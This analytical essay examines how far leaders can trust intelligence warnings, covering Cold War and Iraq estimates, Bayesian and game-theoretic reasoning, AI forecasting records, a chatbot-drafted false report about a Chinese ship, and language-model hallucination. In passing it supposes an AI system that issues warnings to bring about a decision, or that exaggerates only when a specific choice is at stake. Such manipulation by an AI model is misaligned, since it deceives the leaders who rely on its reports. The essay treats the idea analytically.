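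The low forecasts damaged trust in the estimates. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* follows the dispute from the mid-1960s to 1973, when William Colby abolished the office that drafted the estimates. Garthoff thinks the underestimates also heightened the alarm of the 1970s, when many Americans came to fear that improved Soviet missiles could destroy US missiles in a first strike.

### Iraq before 1991 and the Soviet germ programme

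In 1990 American analysts thought Iraq might make one crude nuclear device within a year in a crash effort, but was five to ten years from producing more. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) reported that view alongside what inspectors found after the Gulf War. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors, judged that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. They estimated that the programme employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the air war began, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), and inspectors eventually found more than twenty.

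Analysts had been looking for centrifuges. Iraq was building those too, but its main effort went into electromagnetic separation, which uses a magnet to bend a beam of uranium atoms. The lighter atoms, which a bomb needs, curve more sharply. American engineers had used the method in the 1940s and found it slow, so experts ruled out the possibility that anyone else would use it. Iraq had plenty of cheap electricity and could add modern computer controls, and no export rules covered the parts. Davis and Kay call the oversight a major intelligence error. They are less sure how soon Iraq would have succeeded, because only 8 of the 70 separators planned for its main plant were running when the bombing started.

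This surprise had a lasting effect. In 2002, when analysts were considering the aluminium tubes, they worried about underrating Iraq a second time.

Intelligence agencies missed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its work on them. American officials accused it of cheating, and in the 1980s the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* described a continuing offensive programme. But the agencies had no good measure of the programme's size until insiders defected. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a leading institute, left in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, the deputy head of the organisation that ran the civilian side, followed in autumn 1992. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* puts the true size at about fifty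 research and production centres working wholly or partly on weapons, with capabilities far beyond those of any other known programme.

*Under the Microscope*, a study of declassified American documents, attributes the underestimate mainly to the ambiguity of the research. A laboratory that grows anthrax to test a vaccine looks much like one that grows it for a bomb. It also finds that the agencies gave the subject low priority and assumed that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. The United States had given up germ weapons in 1969 and expected other countries to see as little use in them as it did.

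### A disputed case: the Rumsfeld Commission

It can be hard to tell, even decades later, whether a warning was sound. In 1995 American agencies judged that, over the next 15 years, no country other than the established nuclear powers would develop or acquire a missile that could reach the 48 contiguous states. Critics in Congress thought this judgment was complacent and created a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former secretary of defence. Its members concluded unanimously in July 1998 that North Korea or Iran could threaten the United States with missiles within about five years of deciding to do so. They added that Washington might not know of the decision for several of those years.

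At the end of August North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan, which many people took as proof that the commission was right. But the third stage failed. North Korea did not test a missile of intercontinental range until 2017, so the agencies' forecast, which ran to 2010, turned out to be right.

The commission's defenders reply that it described what the two countries could do once they decided to, and did not predict that they would decide. They are right about the wording, but this leaves a leader little to test, because nobody outside those governments knows whether or when the five years began.

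### How often analysts are right

Famous failures are a poor guide to how often analysts are right, because correct estimates don't prompt inquiries. A better guide is a complete set of forecasts scored against what happened, which few agencies keep. Mandel and Barnes obtained one from Canada for *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014). Fifteen analysts covering the Middle East and Africa had attached numerical probabilities to forecasts in the internal versions of their reports between 2005 and 2011. Two outside experts then judged whether each forecast event had occurred.

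Of the analysts' 1,514 forecasts, 94 percent fell on the right side of even odds. The stated probabilities differed from how often events happened mainly because the analysts were underconfident. Events they called likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were most cautious on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policy. Mandel and Barnes corrected much of this afterwards by moving each forecast further from even odds, for instance from 75 to 90 percent. This cut the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often events happened from about 13 percentage points to under 5.

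A follow-up by the same researchers, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, drew on 3,622 forecasts and found no evidence that easy topics explained the result.

Mandel and Barnes scored only some of the 3,881 analysts' judgements they started with. They left out the quarter that explained past or current events and another 15 percent that were conditional, like the Rumsfeld Commission's. About 16 percent of the remaining forecasts had no number because the analyst had written something like "could" or "might". About 20 percent of those with numbers had outcomes too unclear to score. When Mandel and Barnes put the vague and unclear forecasts back in, treating the vague ones as even odds, accuracy fell only slightly.

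Excluding judgements about the present matters more for weapons. "The plant has begun series production" is a claim about a hidden fact, and there is no set date when everyone learns whether it was true. The Canadian forecasts also looked ahead about a year at most. American analysts in the 1960s were also accurate over that period, but went wrong at five years. The Canadian record shows that careful analysts can forecast political events well, but it gives much less reason to trust an estimate of a secret factory's output in 2028.

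### From a warning to a probability

Even a good record of a system's past warnings would not by itself show how likely the latest warning is to be true. That also depends on the base rate, meaning how often such programmes exist in similar cases.

Bayes' rule combines the two. It is simplest in odds, where a 10 percent chance is 1 to 9:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

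The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a warning is if the threat is real than if it is not. If a system warns in 80 percent of cases where a programme exists and 20 percent of cases where none does, its likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 20, or 4. If the chance of a programme was 10 percent before the warning, the warning raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 4 in 13, or about 31 percent.

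Suppose that in 1,000 cases, 100 rivals have a programme and the system warns about 80 of them. It also warns about 180 of the 900 rivals that have none, so only 80 of its 260 warnings, or about 31 percent, are correct. A leader who hears "80 percent accurate" and assumes that a warning means an 80 percent chance of a programme has overlooked the false warnings about rivals without one.

The false-alarm rate has a large effect here. If the system raised false alarms in only 1 percent of cases without a programme, its likelihood ratio would be 80 and the same warning would raise the probability of a programme to 90 percent. When the first system gives no warning, the probability falls from 10 percent to just under 3 percent. Some risk remains because the system misses 20 of the 100 real programmes.

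These figures hold only if the system's warnings always depend on the evidence. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that it would warn regardless of the evidence, because someone has tampered with it or because it is trying to bring about a decision. The first system then warns in 81 percent of cases where the threat is real (95 percent of 80, plus 5) and in 24 percent of cases where it is not. For the better system, the false-alarm rate rises from 1 percent to almost 6 percent.

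| False-alarm rate | Probability after a warning | With a 5% chance that it would warn regardless |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 27% |
| 1% | 90% | 60% |

The doubt lowers the probability that a warning is correct by four percentage points for the weaker system and thirty for the better one. A small chance of dishonesty adds little to the false alarms of a system that already raises many, but it becomes the main source of them in a system that otherwise raises almost none. Further improvement in accuracy barely helps, because even if the honest version never raised a false alarm, the 5 percent doubt would keep the probability at 64 percent.

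The base rate is often the hardest number to agree on. If the leader had started from even odds, the first system's warning would have raised the probability of a programme to 80 percent instead of 31. The base rate depends on which cases count as similar, for example all hostile states or only those that have hidden a programme before. After 1991 analysts had good reason to raise their starting figure for Iraq. They went wrong when they treated a hidden programme as almost certain, because no realistic evidence could then bring the figure down.

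A second warning also counts for less than it seems if it comes from the same evidence as the first. Two independent warnings from the first system would multiply the odds by 16, raising a 10 percent probability to 64 percent. Two reports based on one engineer's story would multiply the odds by only 4.

### Warnings from a sender who wants alarm

In the extreme case, a sender wants to alarm the leader whether or not the programme exists. It will warn either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and the warning, even if true, gives the leader no reason to change the odds that the programme exists.

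Most senders are less extreme and want only somewhat more alarm than the facts justify, as an air force might when it wants a larger budget. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much such a sender can convey. In their model, the sender knows the facts, and the receiver knows which way the sender leans and makes the decision. The message is cheap talk, meaning that the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot check it.

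Suppose a rival may have any number of missiles from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and the sender wants the leader to prepare for five more than there are. The sender cannot credibly report an exact number. If the leader believed exact reports, the sender would add five to each, the leader would learn to subtract five, and so on. Crawford and Sobel showed that vague messages can still be credible. In the standard version of their model, where each side's loss grows with the square of the error, the sender can use at most three: roughly 0 to 13 missiles, 13 to 47, and 47 to 100. The ranges widen towards the top because the sender would exaggerate upwards. If the sender wants the leader to prepare for at least 25 more missiles than there are, no message conveys any information.

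The result depends on the leader knowing the bias. A leader who wrongly thinks the sender is neutral will believe the exaggerated number. An AI system's bias may be unknown, so the worked example used a 5 percent chance that the system was biased.

A biased sender becomes more useful when the leader can check what it claims. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed a sender that can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. A sender that wants to alarm the leader will show any photographs of missiles it has, so if it shows none, the leader can infer that it probably has none. The inference is weaker if the sender has another reason to withhold evidence. Intelligence agencies often do, because showing a photograph or naming an agent may reveal how they collect information.

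Checking each claim is not enough, because a sender can show only true evidence and still mislead by leaving out the rest. Iraq did buy the aluminium tubes, but the case for a nuclear programme depended on giving little weight to the fact that they fitted rockets. A leader therefore needs to ask what other evidence the sender had, as well as whether the evidence shown is genuine.

Occasional checks can also discourage false claims. Lying is worthwhile only if the gain from a successful lie exceeds the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. If the penalty is ten times the gain, catching slightly more than one lie in ten is enough. This works only on a sender who has something to lose, such as a career or a budget.

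### When a warning is strong enough to act on

A leader does not need to be certain before acting. Let C be the cost of acting on a false warning and B the benefit of acting on a true one, both compared with doing nothing. If the probability that the warning is true is p, acting brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. The gain is larger when p exceeds

p* = C / (C + B)

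The leader should keep the threshold for acting separate from the estimate. Garthoff describes how American estimators leaned towards the worst plausible case because they believed that an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only waste money. B and C already account for those consequences. If analysts raise an honest estimate of 15 percent to 30 percent because the stakes are high, and the leader then applies a low threshold for the same reason, the stakes are counted twice. With a threshold of 20 percent, the leader would act even though the honest estimate was below it.

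The first example is a step the leader can reverse, such as ordering the parts that take longest to make for extra interceptors. If the missiles are real, the head start is worth four times what the parts would cost if the missiles are not real. That makes C 1 and B 4, so the threshold is 20 percent. All four probabilities in the table are above that, so the leader can order the parts without settling whether the system is honest.

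Some steps are harder to reverse than they look. Garthoff criticises the estimators for treating Soviet plans as fixed, when Soviet leaders were partly reacting to American forces. A leader can cancel an order for interceptors, but the rival may already have responded by building more missiles. C should include that risk.

Bombing the plant is irreversible. If the warning is false, the leader has killed people and perhaps started a war over an empty hall. Suppose this would be four times as bad as a successful strike would be good. With C at 4 and B at 1, the threshold is 80 percent. The weaker system's warning falls far short. If the leader fully trusts the better system, its warning is 90 percent likely to be true, which is above the threshold. But if there is a 5 percent chance that the system would have warned whether or not the threat was real, the probability falls to 60 percent and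 the strike is no longer justified.

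## What an honest system can and cannot offer

In the last example, a 5 percent chance of a dishonest warning was enough to rule out the strike. Even if the leader could be certain that the system always reports its own best estimate, they would still need to know how good that estimate is.

### Honesty, accuracy and calibration

An honest system reports its own best estimate. For a leader to rely on that estimate, the system must also be accurate, meaning its statements match the facts, and calibrated, meaning that, for example, events it gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time.

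A system can have one of these properties without the others. In the invented missile case, an honest system could be wrong and a manipulative one could be right by luck. An honest system may also be overconfident, giving a 90 percent probability to claims that prove true 60 percent of the time. With enough past forecasts, a leader can correct consistent overconfidence, much as Mandel and Barnes corrected the Canadian analysts' underconfidence. This correction fails on a manipulative system, because such a system may exaggerate only when a particular decision is at stake.

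Researchers often measure the accuracy of forecasts with the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

Suppose two assessors forecast the same five events in a rival's missile programme over the coming year.

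| Event | Happened? | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight test of the new missile | Yes | 40% | 90% |
| Second test stand built | No | 40% | 20% |
| Missile shown at a parade | Yes | 40% | 70% |
| First launchers deployed | No | 40% | 10% |
| Missile sold abroad | No | 40% | 10% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.24** | **0.032** |

Assessor A was perfectly calibrated on these events, because it gave each a 40 percent chance and two of the five happened. Assessor B was underconfident, because both events it rated likely happened and none of the others did. Five events are too few to establish either assessor's calibration, but B's forecasts are far more useful. A leader who prepares for anything with more than a 20 percent chance would prepare for all five events if relying on A, but only for the two that happened if relying on B.

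The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a system's internal estimate is 30 percent and it reports 30 percent, its expected score is 0.21. If it reports 60 percent instead, its expected score worsens to 0.30. The expected penalty is the square of the exaggeration, here 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. But a system that exaggerated this much in one forecast out of a hundred would worsen its average by only 0.0009, which is far too little to notice. A good score is therefore only weak evidence that the system was honest on the one question that matters most, even though it is strong evidence of accuracy on the scored questions.

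### How AI forecasters compare with people

By late 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as expert human forecasters on public questions that resolve within a few months, though they had been clearly worse a year earlier.

One source of evidence is ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running test of forecasts about future events. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better), according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026 the institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and several AI systems. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*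 gives a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system, made by Cassi AI. This means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large 41 percent of the time.

The human scores in that comparison date from 2024, when superforecasters answered 200 questions. The newest models have answered none of those questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also concedes that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

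Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem by giving people and machines the same questions in the same months. In its spring 2026 tournament, it compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on 99 questions. Zero on its scale means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the people did better. The bots scored −1.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, a bot team scored −20.03 on 93 questions.

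The summer result was closer still. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put the bot team at −0.26, a gap well within the range of chance. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the Metaculus Cup, a separate seasonal contest, for the first time.

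### AI help for military analysts

Forecasting tournaments score only the final probability, but an analyst also has to find the evidence and explain it, often in a hurry. *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI tool helps with that work. The researchers recruited 30 people and analysed results from 29, all serving soldiers. Fourteen had a tool that answered questions, summarised articles and tagged names, and fifteen had an ordinary keyword search.

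Both groups received 50 news articles that mentioned Syria and poison gas. About a third were useful for assessing the 2017 sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, a third mentioned the attack in passing and a third were irrelevant. Participants had 25 minutes to answer questions and cite sources, then five minutes to judge how likely various disputed claims were. The researchers marked their responses against the answers of seven experienced military analysts, who worked without AI or a time limit and took almost four hours on average.

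The soldiers with AI scored higher overall, and their probability estimates were closer to the experts'. They gained most on questions with short factual answers and showed no significant gain on questions that required an argument. They were no more confident in their judgements than the other group.

Time pressure probably explains much of the benefit. Both groups did worse towards the end of the 25 minutes, and those with keyword search got through fewer articles. The experiment shows that AI can help people who cannot read everything, but not that it would improve the work of analysts who can. With so few participants, it also gives only a rough estimate of the benefit. And because answers were marked against the experts' own, a participant who shared an expert's mistake would have earned full marks.

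The tool gave wrong answers to two trick questions. The first was which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the attack, and the correct answer was none. The second was what signs there were of a conventional explosion without any release of gas, and again there were none. Both times the tool found a passage that seemed to fit. Current models are much stronger than the one in this tool, but a leader who asks "What signs are there that the rival is building missiles?" risks the same error.

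Few researchers have studied what happens after the analyst finishes. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem et al., July 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found that researchers had concentrated on collecting and analysing material and had neglected verification, reporting and support for decisions. More than twenty of the studies named hallucination as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system hallucinated. It found a rate of 4 percent, under favourable conditions that other researchers could not reproduce. The studies therefore provide little evidence on whether leaders make better decisions with help from these systems.

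### Does a good public record carry over to secret weapons?

A system that matches the best human forecasters in public tournaments may not be as reliable on secret weapons programmes. A supplier who cites that record as a reason for a leader to trust the system would also need to show that assessing a secret programme is similar enough to forecasting a public event, and that the agency is using the system that earned the record.

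Tournament questions resolve quickly. In spring 2026, Metaculus questions were typically about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter or whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that most of the questions resolved so far had short horizons. The invented missile warning runs to the end of 2028. American forecasts of Soviet missiles in the 1960s showed that success with short-term forecasts is weak evidence that a forecast for a date that far away will be accurate.

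An agency could instead score its system on weapons forecasts, but this would take years. If the system made five forecasts a year, each with 80 percent confidence about an event two years away, the agency would wait seven years for 25 results. A perfectly calibrated system would usually get between 16 and 24 of them right. A system that was right only 65 percent of the time would average about 16, so the agency might still be unable to tell the two apart.

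Testing a system on old cases gives faster results, but the system may have seen the answers in its training data or through a search. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, describes a system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on questions that had already resolved. The system's developers acknowledged that some of its search results contained later information.

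The evidence also differs from that in a forecasting tournament. The bot that won Metaculus's spring tournament drew on news services and web searches, while the invented case has some pictures, one intercepted order and an engineer's second-hand story. Tournament forecasters can also use other people's judgement in the form of market prices, but no market publishes a price on the output of a secret factory. When ForecastBench supplied market prices with its questions, GPT-4.5 mostly copied them, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by 11 August, including the superforecasters and Cassi AI's system, had demonstrably beaten the market price.

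A defender of the supplier's argument can reply that forecasting is a general skill. De Neufville argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI's great advantage is speed, which lets it ground almost every part of a forecast in base rates and detailed analysis. That speed should help with a classified archive too. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the point is plausible.

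How much of the skill carries over is still unknown. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still behind the best people on these. Leaders often ask such questions, for example whether a rival will build more missiles if their own country buys interceptors.

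A rival may gain much more by deceiving an intelligence agency than most people would by deceiving a bot that forecasts car deliveries. Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers had tested AI agents for open-source intelligence only under benign conditions. Leaders can therefore learn almost nothing from a system's public record about how it handles planted evidence.

The record may also come from a different system from the one an agency uses. Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own with the same prompt and different models or settings. GPT-5.1 on a high reasoning setting averaged 11.3 points against the other Metaculus bots. The newer GPT-5.2 scored lower, averaging 8.6 on the same setting and 6.5 on its default setting, though the confidence intervals overlap and the differences may be chance. The leading tournament systems also add their own searches and combine several models, and Alexander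 puts general-purpose models about six months behind them. An agency that licenses a general-purpose model cannot treat a specialist system's results as its own model's, and under the Pentagon's 30-day rule it will soon replace that model.

A strong tournament record supports the narrower conclusion that a system reasons well about public events over a few months, which is a good reason to prefer it to one with a poor record or none. But a leader would also need the system's false-alarm rate on secret programmes to apply Bayes' rule, and the record does not include it.

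### What an honest report should contain

Leaders can do little with a probability on its own. De Neufville argues that they also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so. An honest system can supply both, along with the limits of its search and its record. A better version of the invented warning might read:

> There is a 60 percent chance that the plant is now producing motors in series. We started from 30 percent, the share of comparable new halls that proved to be in production. The evidence is 3.5 times as probable if production has begun as if it has not. Our confidence is low because the human source got the claim second-hand. We looked for motors leaving by rail and found none, but we had pictures of the yard on only 11 days. There is a 60 percent chance that we will see motors leave by mid-2027. Our estimate will rise to 90 percent if we do and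 fall to 15 percent if we do not. This version of the system has no scored record on weapons production.

The original warning said only that the authors would "revise" their judgement if no motors left the plant. This version commits the system to a figure for either result, so the leader can see how much the next year of surveillance is worth and notice if the system later departs from its forecast.

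The leader can also check whether the estimates are consistent with one another. Today's estimate should equal the average of the two later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. Here that is 0.6 × 90 plus 0.4 × 15, or 60. If the estimate were to rise when motors were seen but stay at 60 percent when none were, the average would be above 60 and the estimates would be inconsistent. Sightings can count as evidence of production only if their absence counts at least a little against it, which Team B overlooked.

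## When an honest system is mistaken

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had prepared with a chatbot. Nothing published so far suggests that the chatbot was pursuing its own aim or that China had planted evidence, so the most likely explanation is an honest mistake.

### The Chinese ship

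Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells it in detail. An analyst at Special Operations Command received intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii and entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open material with intercepts from classified government databases, and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard official intelligence report, and circulated it.

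The military prepared to intercept the ship. According to CNN's article, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and one of them and a third source said military planes were in the air. Officials called off the operation just before it began, after they examined the report more closely and found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

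The story rests on four anonymous sources. One called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", but the claim about war is one person's view of how China would have reacted. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to AFP, the news agency whose story The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The type of chatbot may matter less than it seems, because a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

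Four days after the story appeared, IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported that three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had asked for investigations and wanted the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access. Their letter relied on press reports and mentioned only "potential" hallucination, so it does not confirm CNN's account. It also cannot compel an inquiry or change the rules.

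The senators also cited reports that an AI targeting system had used outdated map data in an American strike on Minab, in Iran. Six months earlier, people familiar with the bombing campaign had told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that humans were responsible for a strike on an Iranian school. AI can be blamed for human mistakes, which is one reason to want an official finding about the ship as well.

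If CNN's account is right, three separate failures let the operation get as far as it did. The chatbot's identification was wrong, possibly for ordinary reasons. A manifest describes goods in a few words, and many industrial goods, such as vacuum pumps and carbon fibre, have both civilian and nuclear uses. CIA analysts made a similar mistake in 2002 about Iraq's aluminium tubes.

Parts for nuclear weapons are a very rare cargo. Suppose that one cargo in 10,000 contains them, and that a chatbot flags 99 percent of those cargoes and wrongly flags one innocent cargo in 1,000. Only about 9 percent of the cargoes it flags would contain nuclear parts. If other intelligence had already raised the chance for a particular ship to one in 100, a flag would be right about 91 percent of the time. A commander therefore needs to know why the analyst was looking at that ship.

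The official format hid where the identification had come from. Military readers are accustomed to trusting reports in that format, partly because an analyst once had to do some work to produce one. AI can now produce such a report in seconds, so the format is much weaker evidence that anyone has weighed the sources. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency labels its fully automated reports as machine-generated. Readers may also trust a labelled report too much, a tendency called automation bias, but with a label the officers would at least have known what they were relying on.

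The check found the error only when planes were already in the air and a boarding party was preparing. The ship was moving, so the military had less time than it would have had with a factory. Even so, a specialist in nuclear equipment could probably have compared the manifest with the chatbot's answer before the analyst circulated the report.

### VRYAN, the Soviet warning computer

The ship report was one mistake about one cargo, but the errors around a Soviet computer model called VRYAN lasted for years. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet Union's security and foreign intelligence service, used the model to warn of an American nuclear attack. Its name was a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The main source on it is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders who advised the president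 on intelligence. The US government partly declassified the review in 2015.

KGB specialists developed the model in the mid-1970s. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* says it entered service in 1979. The model compared Soviet with American strength using more than 40,000 weighted inputs, according to Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. About 200 employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, labour, natural resources and currency reserves. The designers chose the kinds of factors they thought had decided the Second World War.

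The model set the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. The KGB considered the country safe at 60 but wanted a 10-point margin above that. At 40 it would be dangerously inferior. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, received monthly reports.

The Advisory Board also relayed a claim that the Soviet Union would attack first within weeks of the score falling below 40. Censors have removed the source, so the claim is hard to assess. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the scores, and could not tell how much the scores influenced the Politburo's thinking. It suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers.

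The score may have been roughly right as a measure of strength, since the Soviet economy was in trouble and American forces were growing. The mistake was to treat capability as evidence of intention. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. But the United States had been far ahead in intercontinental missiles in 1961 and had not attacked. Entering another 40,000 figures about steel or warheads would not have tested that assumption.

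In May 1981 the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, told a conference of his officers that Washington was actively preparing for war. He made warning of a nuclear attack the service's highest priority, and KGB stations abroad began collecting intelligence for the warning programme, VRYAN. They had orders to look for signs of war preparations, and the list came to include the movement of gold and fine paintings, along with activity at banks, slaughterhouses and post offices. Some officers thought headquarters had drawn up its requirements badly because Andropov had set such short deadlines. From February 1983 stations also had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new.

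The Advisory Board called the result a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which worried leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more worried. In March 1984 the London station sent Moscow a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise in a top-priority cable, marked as strategically important and without a specific source. Headquarters had asked about blood drives, so another report described a local campaign for blood donors, and Moscow praised the report as especially interesting. None of the London officers who worked on these political reports believed that an attack was near. Two of them told their chief so, and thought that the station's alarmist reports might be partly to blame.

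A long list of warning signs will produce alarming reports even in peacetime. Suppose a station watches for 100 signs, each with a 5 percent chance of appearing in any two weeks for innocent reasons. If the signs are independent, the station will see an average of five every two weeks, and the chance that it sees none is only 0.6 percent. A report that a station has seen some sign is therefore almost as likely in peacetime as before a war. To learn anything from such a report, Moscow needed to know how many signs the station had looked for and how many it usually saw.

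Some of these reports went into the VRYAN database, although nobody outside the KGB knows how much they changed the score. Much of the cycle would have happened without a computer, because the cables also alarmed the people who read them.

Not everyone in Washington believed the Soviet fear was real. In a December 1983 analysis quoted by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, the CIA said Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger'" and did not expect a military confrontation soon. Two national estimates in 1984 reached the same conclusion. The Advisory Board thought these assessments were far too confident, partly because of information from Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who defected to Britain. But the Board called its own account only a plausible interpretation of incomplete evidence.

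An agency can start the same cycle by telling a language model to search an archive for signs that a rival is building missiles. The model can work through a far longer list than any KGB station could, and it will almost certainly find something.

### Why language models make things up

VRYAN depended on the data that people gave it. A language model can also add false information of its own. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, argues that these hallucinations result partly from how developers train and test the models.

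In the first stage of training, a model learns which text is likely. It can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns that recur millions of times. A person's birthday follows no pattern, and if it appears only once in the training data, the model has little basis for telling the right date from a plausible wrong one. Kalai and colleagues showed that if a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, then after this stage a model should be expected to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

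Later training could teach the model to admit that it does not know, but many tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so the model maximises its expected score by always guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 percent sure.

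OpenAI illustrated the effect with two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by right answers alone would put o4-mini first, although it was wrong almost three times as often as the other model. Both models date from 2025 and are now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. But developers who grade newer models by right answers alone still reward guessing.

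Facts about a secret weapons plant will rarely appear even once in public training data, so a model writing about the plant must take them from the documents it receives. Those documents help, but the model can still fill a gap between them or misread them, as the soldiers' AI tool did with both trick questions about Syria.

Small error rates also add up in a long report. If it makes 50 factual claims and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being invented, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one is invented. That claim may be a minor detail, such as the name of a railway station, or it may be the intercepted order on which the judgement about series production depends.

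### Gaps and slants in training data

A model can also be wrong without making anything up, because the text it learned from gives a distorted picture. Newspapers probably write more about a rival's new missile than about one that its engineers quietly abandoned, so a model trained on such articles may overestimate how often missile programmes succeed. Its training data also end on a certain date, so without newer documents it may describe a programme as active after the rival has cancelled it.

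Governments can add a slant deliberately. Since August 2023, Chinese regulators have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The American government has an interest in such a finding, and DeepSeek has since released newer models, but the result is what one would expect from the Chinese rules.

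An official slant can make a threat look larger or smaller. A model trained to follow the official line may overstate a rival's intentions if that line is that the rival is hostile, or miss a serious weapons programme if the line is that the rival is weak and in decline. In both cases it would present the leader's assumptions as independent analysis. This could happen even without sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a particular user, because the assumptions would already be in the model's training.

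American policy could create a similar problem. An executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Those are reasonable aims for a system that writes threat assessments, but officials decide what counts as neutral, and suppliers want to keep their contracts.

A slant of this kind is harder to find than the one in VRYAN. The KGB's analysts knew they were assuming that superiority would tempt the United States to attack, and a sceptic could have argued with them. A language model's assumptions come from an enormous amount of text, and nobody has written them down.

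### Tests on foreign-policy scenarios

Researchers look for these assumptions by giving models invented crises and recording what they recommend. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a language model play the leaders of eight fictional countries. On each of 14 simulated days, the model chose each country's actions from 27 kinds, from negotiation to nuclear attack. They ran the simulation with five models and three starting situations, one of them peaceful.

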